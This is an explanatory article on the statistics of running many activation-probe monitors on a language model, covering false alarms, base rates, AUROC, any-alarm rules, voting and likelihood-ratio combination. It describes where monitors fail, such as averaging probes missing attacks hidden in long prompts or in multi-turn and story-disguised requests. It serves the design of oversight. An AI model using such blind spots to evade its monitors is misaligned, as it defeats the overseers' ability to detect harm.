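# False alarms and missed detections when many internal-state monitors watch one AI system

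## How one monitor produces alarms, and why most of them are false

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, try to detect when a user is getting help with a cyberattack or when a model working on its own does something its operators would forbid. They can read the text, or they can examine the long lists of numbers the model computes while processing it. A small classifier, called an *internal-state monitor*, can learn which patterns in those numbers tend to accompany harmful requests or actions. It turns the numbers into a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score is high enough.

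Developers often run several of these monitors on one model. A false alarm is a harmless session that sets off an alarm, and a missed detection is a harmful session that sets off none. Developers need a rule for when the whole set raises an alarm, and that rule largely determines how many errors of each kind they get. But even a single decent monitor usually produces far more false alarms than true ones, mainly because harmful sessions are rare.

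### From activations to an alarm

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for the token, typically thousands of numbers long, and these numbers are the token's *activations*. The most common internal-state monitor is an *activation probe*, a small linear or neural classifier that takes activations as input.

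To train one, developers collect texts, label each as harmful or harmless, run them through the model and save the activations. Then they fit the classifier to the labels. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how they did this for Google's Gemini models, with activations from a single layer near the middle. In the simplest probe they tried, the score for a text of $n$ tokens is

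$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b\right)$$

where $x_j$ is the activation vector of token $j$, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce a penalty: $-\log s$ for each harmful text and $-\log(1-s)$ for each harmless one, so that a confident wrong score costs a great deal. The language model itself stays as it was. In use, the developers choose a *threshold* $\tau$, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever $s > \tau$.

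The averaging in that formula can hide attacks in very long prompts. The averaged linear probe of Kramár and colleagues missed 99% of such attacks, since a few harmful lines hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A probe can use the highest-scoring tokens instead, but then every harmless token is another chance for a false alarm. One probe of this kind missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The design Kramár and colleagues chose averages the scores within ten-token windows and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary long prompts.

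Other probes keep a running score. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one for Reflection AI's model Beam. The probe keeps a memory of earlier tokens and updates its score at each new one. In one harmful request, the score climbs from near zero over 19 tokens, and the probe raises an alarm at the first token above the threshold, before the model has answered.

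All this takes little extra computation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway. The Beam probe has about 350,000 adjustable numbers, compared with Beam's 501 billion. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every conversation with a second language model could double the cost of running the service. Their probes did comparable work at less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's cost. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that probes use about a millionth of the computation that medium-sized language models need. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes, which add almost no computation, were about as accurate as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model.

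A probe needs little arithmetic, but running one can still require extra hardware or slow the system. Alfano and colleagues first put their probe on its own processor, beside the four that ran Beam, which added a quarter more hardware. With 64 simultaneous users, output fell by only 0.6%. When the probe shared processors with Beam, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

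At these prices, companies can monitor all their traffic, and some do. Google has put probes into the public versions of Gemini, and Anthropic also uses them, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places probes at the bottom layer of the company's internal monitoring. SecurityWeek reports that these probes check every token a model produces.

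### Counting alarms

A probe that scores every token could raise an alarm at every token, but the response to an alarm usually involves more than one token. A refusal deprives a user of one answer, and a review requires an analyst to read one session. The *alarm unit* is the span over which one alarm is counted and handled, whether a token, a turn, a session or a whole task, and an error rate can't be interpreted until the unit is specified. Half the conversations in the test set of Alfano and colleagues are longer than 19,200 tokens. If each token in a harmless session of that length had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in the session could be as high as 1.9%. It would probably be lower, since neighbouring tokens get similar scores and false alarms therefore cluster. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by the session because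 one false flag anywhere in a session can interrupt it.

Four quantities describe a monitor at a given threshold, once the unit is fixed:

- The *base rate*, $\pi$, is the share of all units that are harmful.
- The *detection rate*, $d$, is the share of harmful units that raise an alarm. The rest are missed detections.
- The *false alarm rate*, $f$, is the share of harmless units that raise an alarm.
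- *Precision* is the share of alarms that are true.

The last two are easy to confuse. A false alarm rate of 1% means that 1% of harmless sessions raise an alarm, not that 1% of alarms are false. Because there are a great many harmless sessions, false alarms can outnumber true ones even at that rate.

Precision follows from the other three. Out of $N$ units, $\pi N$ are harmful and the monitor flags $d\pi N$ of them. The other $(1-\pi)N$ are harmless and it flags $f(1-\pi)N$. Divide the true alarms by all the alarms and $N$ cancels:

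$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, the general formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The rule is simpler in terms of odds, because the odds that a flagged unit is harmful are the odds before the alarm, $\pi/(1-\pi)$, multiplied by $d/f$.

Suppose a company handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. It has ten monitors, each with a false alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 70% per session, and staff who can review 500 alarms a day. If it switches on one monitor, that monitor flags 7 of the 10 harmful sessions and 1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, which is about 10,000. Its precision is 7 in 10,007, or 0.07%.

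The monitor is still useful in this example. Before an alarm, the odds that a session is harmful are 1 to 99,999. The alarm multiplies those odds by 70, to roughly 1 to 1,430, so the flagged session is much more likely to be harmful than before but is still almost certainly harmless.

The example's error rates are not especially pessimistic. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. It missed 8.6% of plainly worded attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns, and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. The example's base rate is less certain. If 1,000 of the million sessions were harmful instead of 10, the same monitor would have a precision of 6.5%, which many analysts could accept.

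Test sets usually contain a much higher share of harmful conversations than real traffic does. Of the 6,282 test conversations that Alfano and colleagues used, 2,828 (45%) contained something harmful. On that set, about 98% of the example monitor's alarms would be true. The imbalance is reasonable, because researchers need many harmful cases to measure a detection rate, but it makes precision measured on such a set almost useless to an operator.

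### Axelsson's argument

Computer security researchers faced this problem in the 1990s. Intrusion detection systems scan a network's logs for signs of a break-in, and most researchers were trying to make them catch more kinds of attack. Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, argued that they should focus on reducing false alarms instead. He made the argument in a 1999 conference paper and again in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is right 99% of the time, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

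Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen computers that produce 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so 20 of the million records are signs of attack, a base rate of 0.00002. Even a detector that catches all 20 needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. If the detection rate drops from 100% to 70% at that false alarm rate, precision (the share of alarms that are true) falls only from 66% to 58%. If detection stays perfect but the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to 2%.

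The asymmetry comes straight from the formula. A detection rate can never exceed 1, so improving it from 70% can multiply the odds by 1.43 at most. A false alarm rate can go on falling by factors of ten. Axelsson concluded that what limits an intrusion detection system is its ability to suppress false alarms, far more than its ability to recognise attacks. The same holds for the company with a million sessions, whose base rate is half of Axelsson's:

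| Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 7 | 10,000 | 0.07% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.10% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 7 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 70% | 0.01% | 7 | 100 | 6.5% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 7 | 10 | 41% |

A perfect detection rate adds three true alarms a day and doesn't reduce the number of false ones. Axelsson's point is about whether anyone can find the true alarms among the false ones. Missed detections could still matter enormously if one of those three alarms came from a session in which somebody got help with an attack on a hospital.

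The real situation is somewhat better than these figures suggest. Axelsson counts individual log records, so an attack that leaves ten records gives the detector ten chances to catch it. An analyst may also dismiss fifty identical false alarms at one glance. Still, a great many alarms would have to be grouped this way for 10,000 a day to take as little work as 500.

### What AUROC leaves out

With a lower threshold, a monitor catches more harmful sessions but also flags more harmless ones. Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Researchers commonly summarise a probe by the area under this curve, the *AUROC*, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful unit scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and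 random guessing gives 0.5.

That definition does not include the base rate, so AUROC does not determine precision. AUROC also averages over every false alarm rate from 0 to 100%, most of which the company in the example cannot use. It can review 500 alarms per million sessions, so if people are to check every alarm, the false alarm rate must be below 0.05%. That part of the curve can contribute at most 0.0005 to the area.

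Comparing monitors by AUROC can mislead badly, as two invented examples show. The first monitor catches no harmful sessions until its false alarm rate reaches 1%, then catches all of them, which gives it an AUROC of 0.99. The second gives 70% of harmful sessions a higher score than any harmless one and scores the remaining 30% at random, for an AUROC of 0.85. With 500 reviews a day, the first would never find a harmful session, while the second would find seven a day without a false alarm.

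A real probe can have a high AUROC and still miss harmful cases at the threshold chosen for alarms. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe with an AUROC of 0.922 that caught none of 38 harmful cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

A milder case comes from Alfano and colleagues, who compared their probe with three language models on 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless ones about cybersecurity. The probe narrowly had the highest AUROC, at 0.962. All three language models scored higher on *partial* AUROC, which counts only the part of the curve below a chosen false alarm rate, here 10%. The margins are small compared with the sampling error, and a 10% cut-off is still generous when it would mean 100,000 false alarms a day. The counts at a fixed threshold are more informative. At the stricter of two settings, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful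 requests and flagged 15 of the 750 harmless ones. One of the language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, caught only 52.7% but flagged just one harmless request. At ten harmful units in a million, those rates would give the language model a precision of about 0.4%, more than ten times the probe's 0.03%. The 0.4% is very rough because it rests on a single false alarm, but it reverses the AUROC ranking.

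### What an alarm sets off

How much 10,000 false alarms a day matter depends on what each one triggers. Axelsson had in mind alarms that go to a security officer, who has limited time to deal with them. A monitor on a language model can also trigger responses other than review by a person.

The bluntest response to an alarm is automatic refusal, where the model stops and declines to help. It takes no analyst time, and the whole burden of a false alarm falls on a user who asked for something harmless. In the example that is 10,000 people a day, concentrated, if real probes are any guide, among those who do legitimate security work. To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate, and 25 times the weight of the false alarm rate on harmless cybersecurity questions, where they thought an occasional mistake acceptable.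 But the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic and the miss rate apply to groups of very different sizes. In the example, one percentage point of false alarms is 10,000 sessions and ten percentage points of misses is one session, so the weights would treat 10,000 false alarms and one miss as equally bad.

An alarm can instead trigger a review by a larger and slower model, which reads the flagged session. Each review takes computation and perhaps adds a short delay. One monitor's 10,007 alarms are 1% of the traffic, so the second model uses about a hundredth of the computation it would need to read everything, and a precision of 0.07% hardly matters at this stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic system that works this way. Its first stage can flag more sessions because it passes them on instead of refusing them.

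Reviewing 10,007 alarms at five minutes each would take 834 hours, the full working day of about a hundred people. The staff in the example can examine 500. If they pick at random, they will find a true alarm about once every three days, and for each one they find, about 28 harmful sessions will go unflagged or unread. Review also tends to come late. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents, which reads transcripts rather than activations, examines sessions after they end and sends the suspicious ones to people. Such an alarm can lead to a banned account or a repaired safeguard, but it comes too late to stop the session that triggered it.

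An alarm may interrupt an agent, a model that carries out long tasks with tools, in the middle of its task. This can prevent harm, but a false alarm may discard an hour of good work or leave a job half done, and longer tasks give more chances for false alarms. According to IT Brief, OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the controls on one of its internal agents conservative and later tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

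So a false alarm rate of 1% may be easy to manage for a monitor that only triggers a check by another model, but unworkable for one that calls in a person. The company in the example still has nine monitors switched off, each of which might catch some of the three harmful sessions that the first one misses. There are three main views on how to use them. Some people favor an *any-alarm rule*, which raises an alarm when at least one monitor fires, because a missed attack does far more harm than a wasted check. Others want the monitors' evidence to agree, because a harmless session seldom looks suspicious in several ways at once. They would use either an *agreement rule*, which requires several monitors to fire, or a *combined score* with a single threshold. Advocates of *staged review* would let a monitor that is cheap to run flag freely, then pass what it flags through a series of more expensive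 reviewers, so that people see only what is left at the end.

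## The case for alarming when any monitor fires

A hospital bedside monitor has a separate limit for each vital sign. The alarm sounds if the patient's heart rate climbs too high or blood oxygen falls too low. It shouldn't wait for both, because a patient can be dying while one of the two looks normal. People who favor the any-alarm rule apply the same reasoning to the monitors on a language model.

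Supporters of alarming when any monitor fires point out that harms differ in kind. A probe trained to recognise malware is unlikely to react when someone asks how to modify a virus that infects people. If only one of ten monitors covers biology, requiring a second monitor to agree would let nearly every dangerous biology session through. A missed detection also does more harm than a false alarm. Someone who gets working instructions for an attack keeps them, while a false alarm leads to a refusal, a short delay or a few minutes of work for an analyst.

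Companies build probes for particular harms. Kramár and colleagues built theirs for misuse in cybersecurity. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic developed six probes to track different forms of cybersecurity misuse. For the later Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers exclude activities such as fraud and game cheating, some of which Anthropic blocks with separate classifiers.

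OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explicitly describes an any-alarm rule. Several fast classifiers, some of which read activations, check whether a conversation touches on biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The system sends the conversation to a slower reasoning model "if it is flagged by any classifier", and that model decides whether to block the answer.

Security engineers call this kind of layering defence in depth. An attack succeeds only if every layer misses it. If ten monitors each miss 30% of harmful sessions, and their misses are independent, all ten miss the same session about six times in a million. This figure depends heavily on independence, which OpenAI tries to get closer to by training the model's own biology refusals separately from the classifiers.

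These companies admit that this burdens harmless users. Anthropic says its classifiers block a "safety margin" of mostly harmless requests to be surer of catching the dangerous ones, and it made that margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, also at Anthropic, expect real-time blocking to create friction for legitimate security research.

Tests outside these companies show that adding a second detector can help but can also do more harm than good. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that the best single detector caught 46 of 49 test cases, the best pair caught 48, and a third detector added nothing. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) compared tools that look for malware in npm, a public library of JavaScript code. One pair under an any-alarm rule caught 97% of the malicious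 packages and balanced precision and detection better than any single tool. In another pair, the second tool added 665 true alarms and 6,015 false ones, which cut precision from 97% to 50%. The strongest tools generally did worse when paired, because they had missed few malicious packages that a second tool could catch.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose $n$ monitors each have a false alarm rate of $f$. A harmless session raises no alarm only if every monitor stays below its threshold. If the false alarms are independent, so that one monitor's mistake is no guide to another's, this happens with probability $(1-f)^n$. The false alarm rate of the whole set is therefore

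$$F = 1-(1-f)^n$$

Without independence, the exact rate depends on how far the false alarms overlap, but it has limits:

$$f \le F \le \min(1,\, nf)$$

$F$ can't be lower than $f$, because the set flags every session that any single monitor flags. The two are equal when all the monitors flag the same harmless sessions. The upper limit on $F$ comes from adding up the false alarms of all the monitors. This sum counts a session twice if two monitors flag it, so it can be higher than the number of harmless sessions flagged, but never lower. This limit is called the union bound, and the set reaches it when no two monitors flag the same harmless session.

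At the company with a million sessions a day, ten independent monitors with a 1% false alarm rate each give $F = 1-0.99^{10} = 9.56\%$, or about 95,600 false alarms a day. The total would be 10,000 if the monitors' false alarms always coincided and 100,000 if they never did, so independence is already close to the worst case. If each monitor detects 70% of harmful sessions, the same formula gives a combined detection rate of 99.999%, so the company catches practically all of its ten harmful sessions a day, and about one alarm in 9,600 is true.

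If all ten monitors look for the same harms, most of them catch almost nothing that the others miss. Three would already catch 97% of the harmful sessions. The tenth adds about 9,100 false alarms a day, and about once in twenty years it catches a harmful session that the other nine missed. If each monitor instead covers a different harm, and each harm accounts for one session a day, the tenth adds the same number of false alarms but catches a harmful session that the others would miss on about two days in three. Alarming when any monitor fires is therefore much easier to defend when the monitors cover different harms.

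In practice, false alarms do overlap. *Send Probabilities, Not Answers* (2026) describes teams of AI agents that each watch one camera and report which kinds of object they see. The team answers yes if any agent does. A single agent wrongly reported about 7% of the kinds that were absent. The team was right about 79.9% of absent kinds with four cameras, but only about 46.6% with 32. If the 32 agents had made their errors independently, the team would have been right about only 10% of absent kinds. These results don't show how far monitors on a language model share their mistakes, which has to be examined separately for harmless and harmful sessions. They do support the worry about requiring agreement, since rules that required agents to agree reduced false alarms but missed objects that only one camera could see.

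Repeated readings raise the chance of a false alarm just as extra monitors do, because each reading counts as another chance in the formula. Gao applies it to one monitor that reads the same task several times. A false alarm rate of 5% per reading becomes 22.6% over five independent readings, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. If ten monitors each read a session at ten points, the hundred readings would flag 63% of harmless sessions even at a 1% false alarm rate per reading, assuming they are independent. The 1% in the company's case is a rate per session, so it already includes any repeated readings.

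Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, found this problem with a probe that works well on single readings. One AI agent presses another, for up to twenty rounds, to reveal a secret that the second agent's operator has told it to protect. The probe reads the second agent's activations just before the agent writes anything. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless readings, it caught 82% of the leaks in new episodes with the model Qwen3-32B. But episodes in which the agent came under pressure had about twenty scored readings on average, and twenty independent readings, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Raghav found that halting the agent on any alarm would stop most harmless episodes.

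One remedy is to define the error over the whole sequence. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a false alarm whenever a safe output crosses the threshold at any step, and sets the threshold to control the rate of these alarms. Developers can also train a probe to avoid them. Alfano and colleagues trained theirs with a penalty that falls most heavily on the highest-scoring tokens in each stretch of text, which in harmless text are the tokens most likely to set off a false alarm.

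### Dividing up a false alarm budget

Defenders of the any-alarm rule can reasonably reply to the figure of 95,600 that the thresholds are adjustable. If the company can tolerate a total false alarm rate of $\alpha$, it can raise each monitor's threshold until the combined rate falls to $\alpha$.

Statisticians worked this out for researchers who run many tests at once. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) gives the standard case: ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. The *Bonferroni correction* allows each of $n$ tests a rate of $\alpha/n$. By the union bound, the total is then at most $\alpha$, however much the false positives overlap. The *Šidák correction* allows each test

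$$1-(1-\alpha)^{1/n}$$

which makes the total exactly $\alpha$ if the tests are independent. At the low rates that matter here, the two corrections are almost identical. Holm's method, a well-known refinement of Bonferroni, doesn't help with this problem. It relaxes the standard for further tests after one has passed, but the any-alarm rule has already raised its alarm by then.

*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) explains when such a correction is needed, using the example of a company testing a change to its product. If a false positive on any one measure of success could get the change released, the company has to correct for the number of measures. Measures that can only block the release don't need this correction. The any-alarm rule does need it, because a false positive from one monitor is enough to raise the alarm.

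The company's staff can review 500 alarms a day, which is 0.05% of its traffic, so Bonferroni leaves each of the ten monitors 0.005%. To see what happens to detection, one has to assume something about the scores. Suppose each monitor's scores on harmless sessions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores on harmful sessions follow one of the same width with mean $\mu$. The detection rate is then

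$$d = \Phi(\mu - \tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. A 1% false alarm rate puts the threshold at 2.33, and a detection rate of 70% at that threshold means that $\mu$ is 2.85. For a false alarm rate of 0.005%, the threshold has to rise to 3.89, and detection drops to $\Phi(-1.04)$, about 15%.

Suppose ten monitors split a false-alarm budget of 0.05% equally, and each catches 15% of harmful sessions. If their detections are independent, together they catch $1-0.85^{10}$, or about 80%. A single monitor with the entire budget would catch 33%. The ten monitors do better because cutting a monitor's budget to a tenth only roughly halves its detection rate.

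| Arrangement | False alarms a day | Harmful sessions caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor at 1% | 10,000 | 7 |
| Ten independent monitors at 1% each | 95,600 | almost 10 |
| One monitor at 0.05% | 500 | 3.3 |
| Ten independent monitors at 0.005% each | 500 | 8 |
| Ten monitors at 0.005% each that all catch the same harmful sessions | at most 500 | 1.5 |
| Ten monitors at 0.005% each, one per harm | at most 500 | 1.5 |

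The last two rows count against the any-alarm rule. If the monitors all catch the same sessions, splitting the budget between them is worse than giving it all to one. If each monitor covers a different harm, no other monitor can catch the sessions it misses, and the set again catches only 15%. Reaching 80% requires every monitor to have its own chance of catching every harmful session. But the case for the rule began with monitors that each detect only one kind of harm, and those lose the most detections when the thresholds go up. They still catch more than a single specialist, which even with the whole budget would find one harmful session every three days and miss nine out of ten kinds of harm.

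The budget can be split unevenly. The union bound holds for any set of rates that add up to $\alpha$, so a company could give half of its 500 reviews to the monitor for biological weapons and divide the rest among the other nine. The company would have to choose the split by judging which misses are worst, because the union bound doesn't determine it.

Setting such high thresholds is also hard in practice. A rate of 0.005% is one harmless session in 20,000, and a few hundred examples are too few to locate that threshold. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) monitors five internal statistics of a language model for movement in either direction and raises an alarm when any of the ten tests fires. The union bound was meant to guarantee the total false alarm rate, but false alarms on held-out healthy data showed that the individual tests exceeded their limits. In a related simulation with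 twelve independent channels, thresholds that gave no false alarms on two calibration series gave false alarms on 98.5% of new series. *ReAP* (2026), a system that raises an alarm if either of two monitors predicts that a robot will fail, offers no guarantee for the pair. Its designers instead measured the combined false alarm rate on held-out data.

Bonferroni limits the chance of any false alarm on a given session. Another approach, which *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes as much less conservative, limits the share of alarms that are false. The average of that share is the *false discovery rate*, which is usually controlled with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The procedure gives each of $m$ sessions a p-value, the share of harmless sessions that score at least as high. It then ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest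 rank $k$ at which the p-value is no more than $kq/m$, and flags the $k$ sessions with the smallest p-values. If the sessions are independent, on average no more than a share $q$ of the flagged ones will be harmless.

The procedure is lenient when many of the $m$ cases are real but extremely strict when only ten in a million are. To flag a single session with $q$ at 50%, the company would need a p-value of one in two million or lower, while a budget of 500 reviews lets one monitor flag any session with a p-value below one in two thousand. Under the same bell curves, a monitor half of whose alarms were true would find one harmful session about every eleven days. Bell curves are unreliable that far into the tail, but the stricter threshold would still find fewer harmful sessions. With a fixed number of reviewers, it makes more sense to use all their time, even though about 98% of the alarms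 from the ten tightened monitors would be false. A limit on false discoveries fits better where an alarm leads directly to a penalty, such as a banned account, and each false alarm wrongs someone.

### How often a useful monitor can be wrong

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, worked out how precise a monitor has to be when an alarm only prompts a model to reconsider its last step.

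Four small open-weight models solved mathematics problems step by step and stated their confidence after each step. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first error in each faulty solution. Theron cut the solutions off at that point, changed the stated confidence to either 10% or 95%, and let the models continue. The 10% figure served as an alarm. Theron then did the same to solutions that were correct so far, to measure the harm a false alarm does.

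In one version, the instructions told the model to re-examine its work if its confidence was below 50%. There the alarm raised the share of faulty solutions that Qwen2.5-7B rescued from 23% to 38%. On sound solutions, it lowered the share that ended correctly from 89.8% to 84%. If a true alarm gains $\Delta_{\text{err}}$ and a false one loses $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$, the alarms help on balance when precision is above

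$$\pi^* = \frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\Delta_{\text{err}} + \Delta_{\text{clean}}}$$

For Qwen, the break-even precision was 27.7%, so more than 70% of a monitor's alarms could be false and the rethinking they triggered would still improve the model's answers overall. The threshold for Phi-4 was 20.5%, though its loss from rethinking sound solutions was not statistically significant. Llama-3.1-8B needed a precision of 58.9% because needless rethinking did a lot of damage to its answers, and Mistral-7B needed 81.4% because it rarely corrected real errors.

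Theron ran no monitor in these trials. The alarm always came at the first wrong step, which a real monitor would have to find. A real monitor would also read the earlier steps. If its false alarm rate were 5% per step, a solution whose first error is at step six would have only a 77% chance of getting that far without a false alarm. The models were also small, with at most 14.7 billion parameters. Most importantly, even Phi-4's 20.5% is about 2,000 times the precision of the company's ten monitors at their original thresholds.

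Under the formula, alarming when any monitor fires is worthwhile only if the benefit of a true alarm, divided by the loss from a false one, exceeds the number of false alarms per true alarm. At the original thresholds, that number is about 9,600. The company could easily accept this ratio if an alarm only sent the session to another model, as at OpenAI, though that model would then read about a tenth of the company's traffic. If analysts reviewed the alarms instead, at five minutes each, they would spend about 800 hours for every harmful session they found. With the tightened thresholds, they would spend about five hours, provided the ten monitors make their mistakes independently.

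## The case for requiring monitors to agree, by vote or by combined score

People who favor requiring agreement would keep the original thresholds and ignore any monitor that fires alone. A harmless session usually triggers a monitor by accident, through an odd phrase or an unusual topic that may not trigger the other nine. But if someone is building malware in the session, all ten monitors have something to detect.

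Suppose two monitors each flag 1% of harmless sessions, and their false alarms are independent. Both will flag about one harmless session in 10,000, so a rule that requires both to flag a session cuts the company's false alarms by 99%, from 10,000 a day with one monitor to 100. If each monitor catches 70% of harmful sessions, again independently, the rule catches 49%, which is 30% fewer than one monitor catches alone.

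### Counting votes

The strictest agreement rule raises an alarm only when all $n$ monitors fire. If each monitor has false alarm rate $f$ and detection rate $d$, and they err independently, the combined rates are $f^n$ and $d^n$. With ten monitors, the company would almost never see a false alarm, but it would catch only $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%, of harmful sessions, about one session every three and a half days.

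A looser rule needs only $k$ of the $n$ monitors. The chance that one particular group of $j$ monitors fires on a harmless session while the rest stay silent is $f^j(1-f)^{n-j}$, and there are $\binom{n}{j}$ such groups. Adding up every number of votes from $k$ to $n$ gives the false alarm rate

$$F_k = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} f^j (1-f)^{n-j}$$

The same sum with $d$ in place of $f$ gives the detection rate. Setting $k=1$ gives the any-alarm rule, and $k=n$ gives the unanimous rule.

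| Votes needed, of 10 | False alarms a day | Harmful sessions caught, of 10 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95,600 | almost 10 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 4,270 | almost 10 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 114 | 9.98 | 8% |
| 4 | 2 | 9.9 | 83% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 9.5 | 99.7% |
| 10 | practically none | 0.3 | practically 100% |

If the company requires three votes, it catches 99.8% of harmful sessions and has 114 false alarms a day to review, within its limit of 500. Harmful sessions get an average of seven votes and harmless ones get 0.1, which leaves a wide gap in which to set the cut-off.

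These results assume that the monitors make mistakes independently. Suppose that one harmless session in a thousand sets off every monitor, perhaps because an engineer is testing their own company's defences. Even a unanimous vote would flag those 1,000 sessions a day, and they would cut the precision of the three-vote rule from 8% to under 1%. Real probes do share some mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs of probes on different language models both accepted between 1.4% and 16.8% of false statements, depending on the dataset.

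The unanimous rule shows how heavily the results depend on the assumption that monitors err independently. The company could also lower this rule's thresholds until it produced 500 false alarms a day. Under the bell curves used earlier, each of the ten monitors could then flag 47% of harmless sessions, and together they would catch 97% of the harmful ones. It is hard to believe that ten real monitors, each flagging nearly half of all traffic, would agree on only one harmless session in 2,000.

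Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, set up a vote among detectors on different layers of a single model. Their system looks for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email the model will read. Each layer has its own threshold, which at most a share $\beta$ of harmless inputs should cross. For $n$ layers and $k$ required votes, Chen and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sum of independent variables strays from its average, to show that

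$$F \le \exp\left(-2n\left(\frac{k}{n}-\beta\right)^2\right)$$

If the required share of votes stays above $\beta$, this limit shrinks exponentially as the number of layers grows. The limit is loose. For seven layers, four required votes and $\beta$ of 10%, it is 4.5%, while the binomial sum gives 0.27%. Both figures assume that the layers are independent, which is optimistic because each layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold.

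In the main tests, on eight types of attack, the system missed at most 0.21% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 0.29%, but only 2.9% fits the accuracy in its results table.) Some single layers were about as accurate as the vote, but their rates of false alarms or misses were less stable. At a rate of 2.9%, the company would still get 29,000 false alarms a day, so this vote alone would not reduce the alarms to a number its staff could review.

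### What a vote throws away

A vote treats a score just over the threshold like one far above it, and a score just under the threshold like one near zero. Suppose ten monitors each have a threshold of 2.33, and their scores on harmless sessions are independent, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A session that scores 2.2 on all ten gets no votes, although its total of 22 is almost seven standard deviations above the average total for harmless sessions. Another session scores 2.4 on three monitors and −0.5 on the other seven. Its three votes raise an alarm, although about one harmless session in eight has a total at least as high.

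Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out in 1933 what the best possible rule is. Write $x$ for the full list of scores a session receives, $p_1(x)$ for the probability of that list if the session is harmful, and $p_0(x)$ for its probability if the session is harmless. (For continuous scores these are probability densities.) The *likelihood ratio* is

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

By the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, no rule with a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ detects more than the rule that raises an alarm whenever $\Lambda(x)$ exceeds a cut-off $c$, where $c$ makes the false alarm rate exactly $\alpha$. Each list of scores that the company decides to flag adds $p_0(x)$ to the false alarm rate and $p_1(x)$ to the detection rate. The company therefore gets the most detection by flagging the lists with the highest $p_1/p_0$ first and stopping when the false alarm rate reaches $\alpha$.

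Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that a session is harmful by the likelihood ratio. In the company's case, the ratio must be about 100,000 for harm to be as likely as not, but a single monitor's alarm has a ratio of only 70.

If the monitors' scores are independent among harmful sessions and also among harmless ones, the probabilities multiply, and the logarithm of the ratio becomes a sum with one term per monitor:

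$$\log \Lambda(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p_{1,i}(s_i)}{p_{0,i}(s_i)}$$

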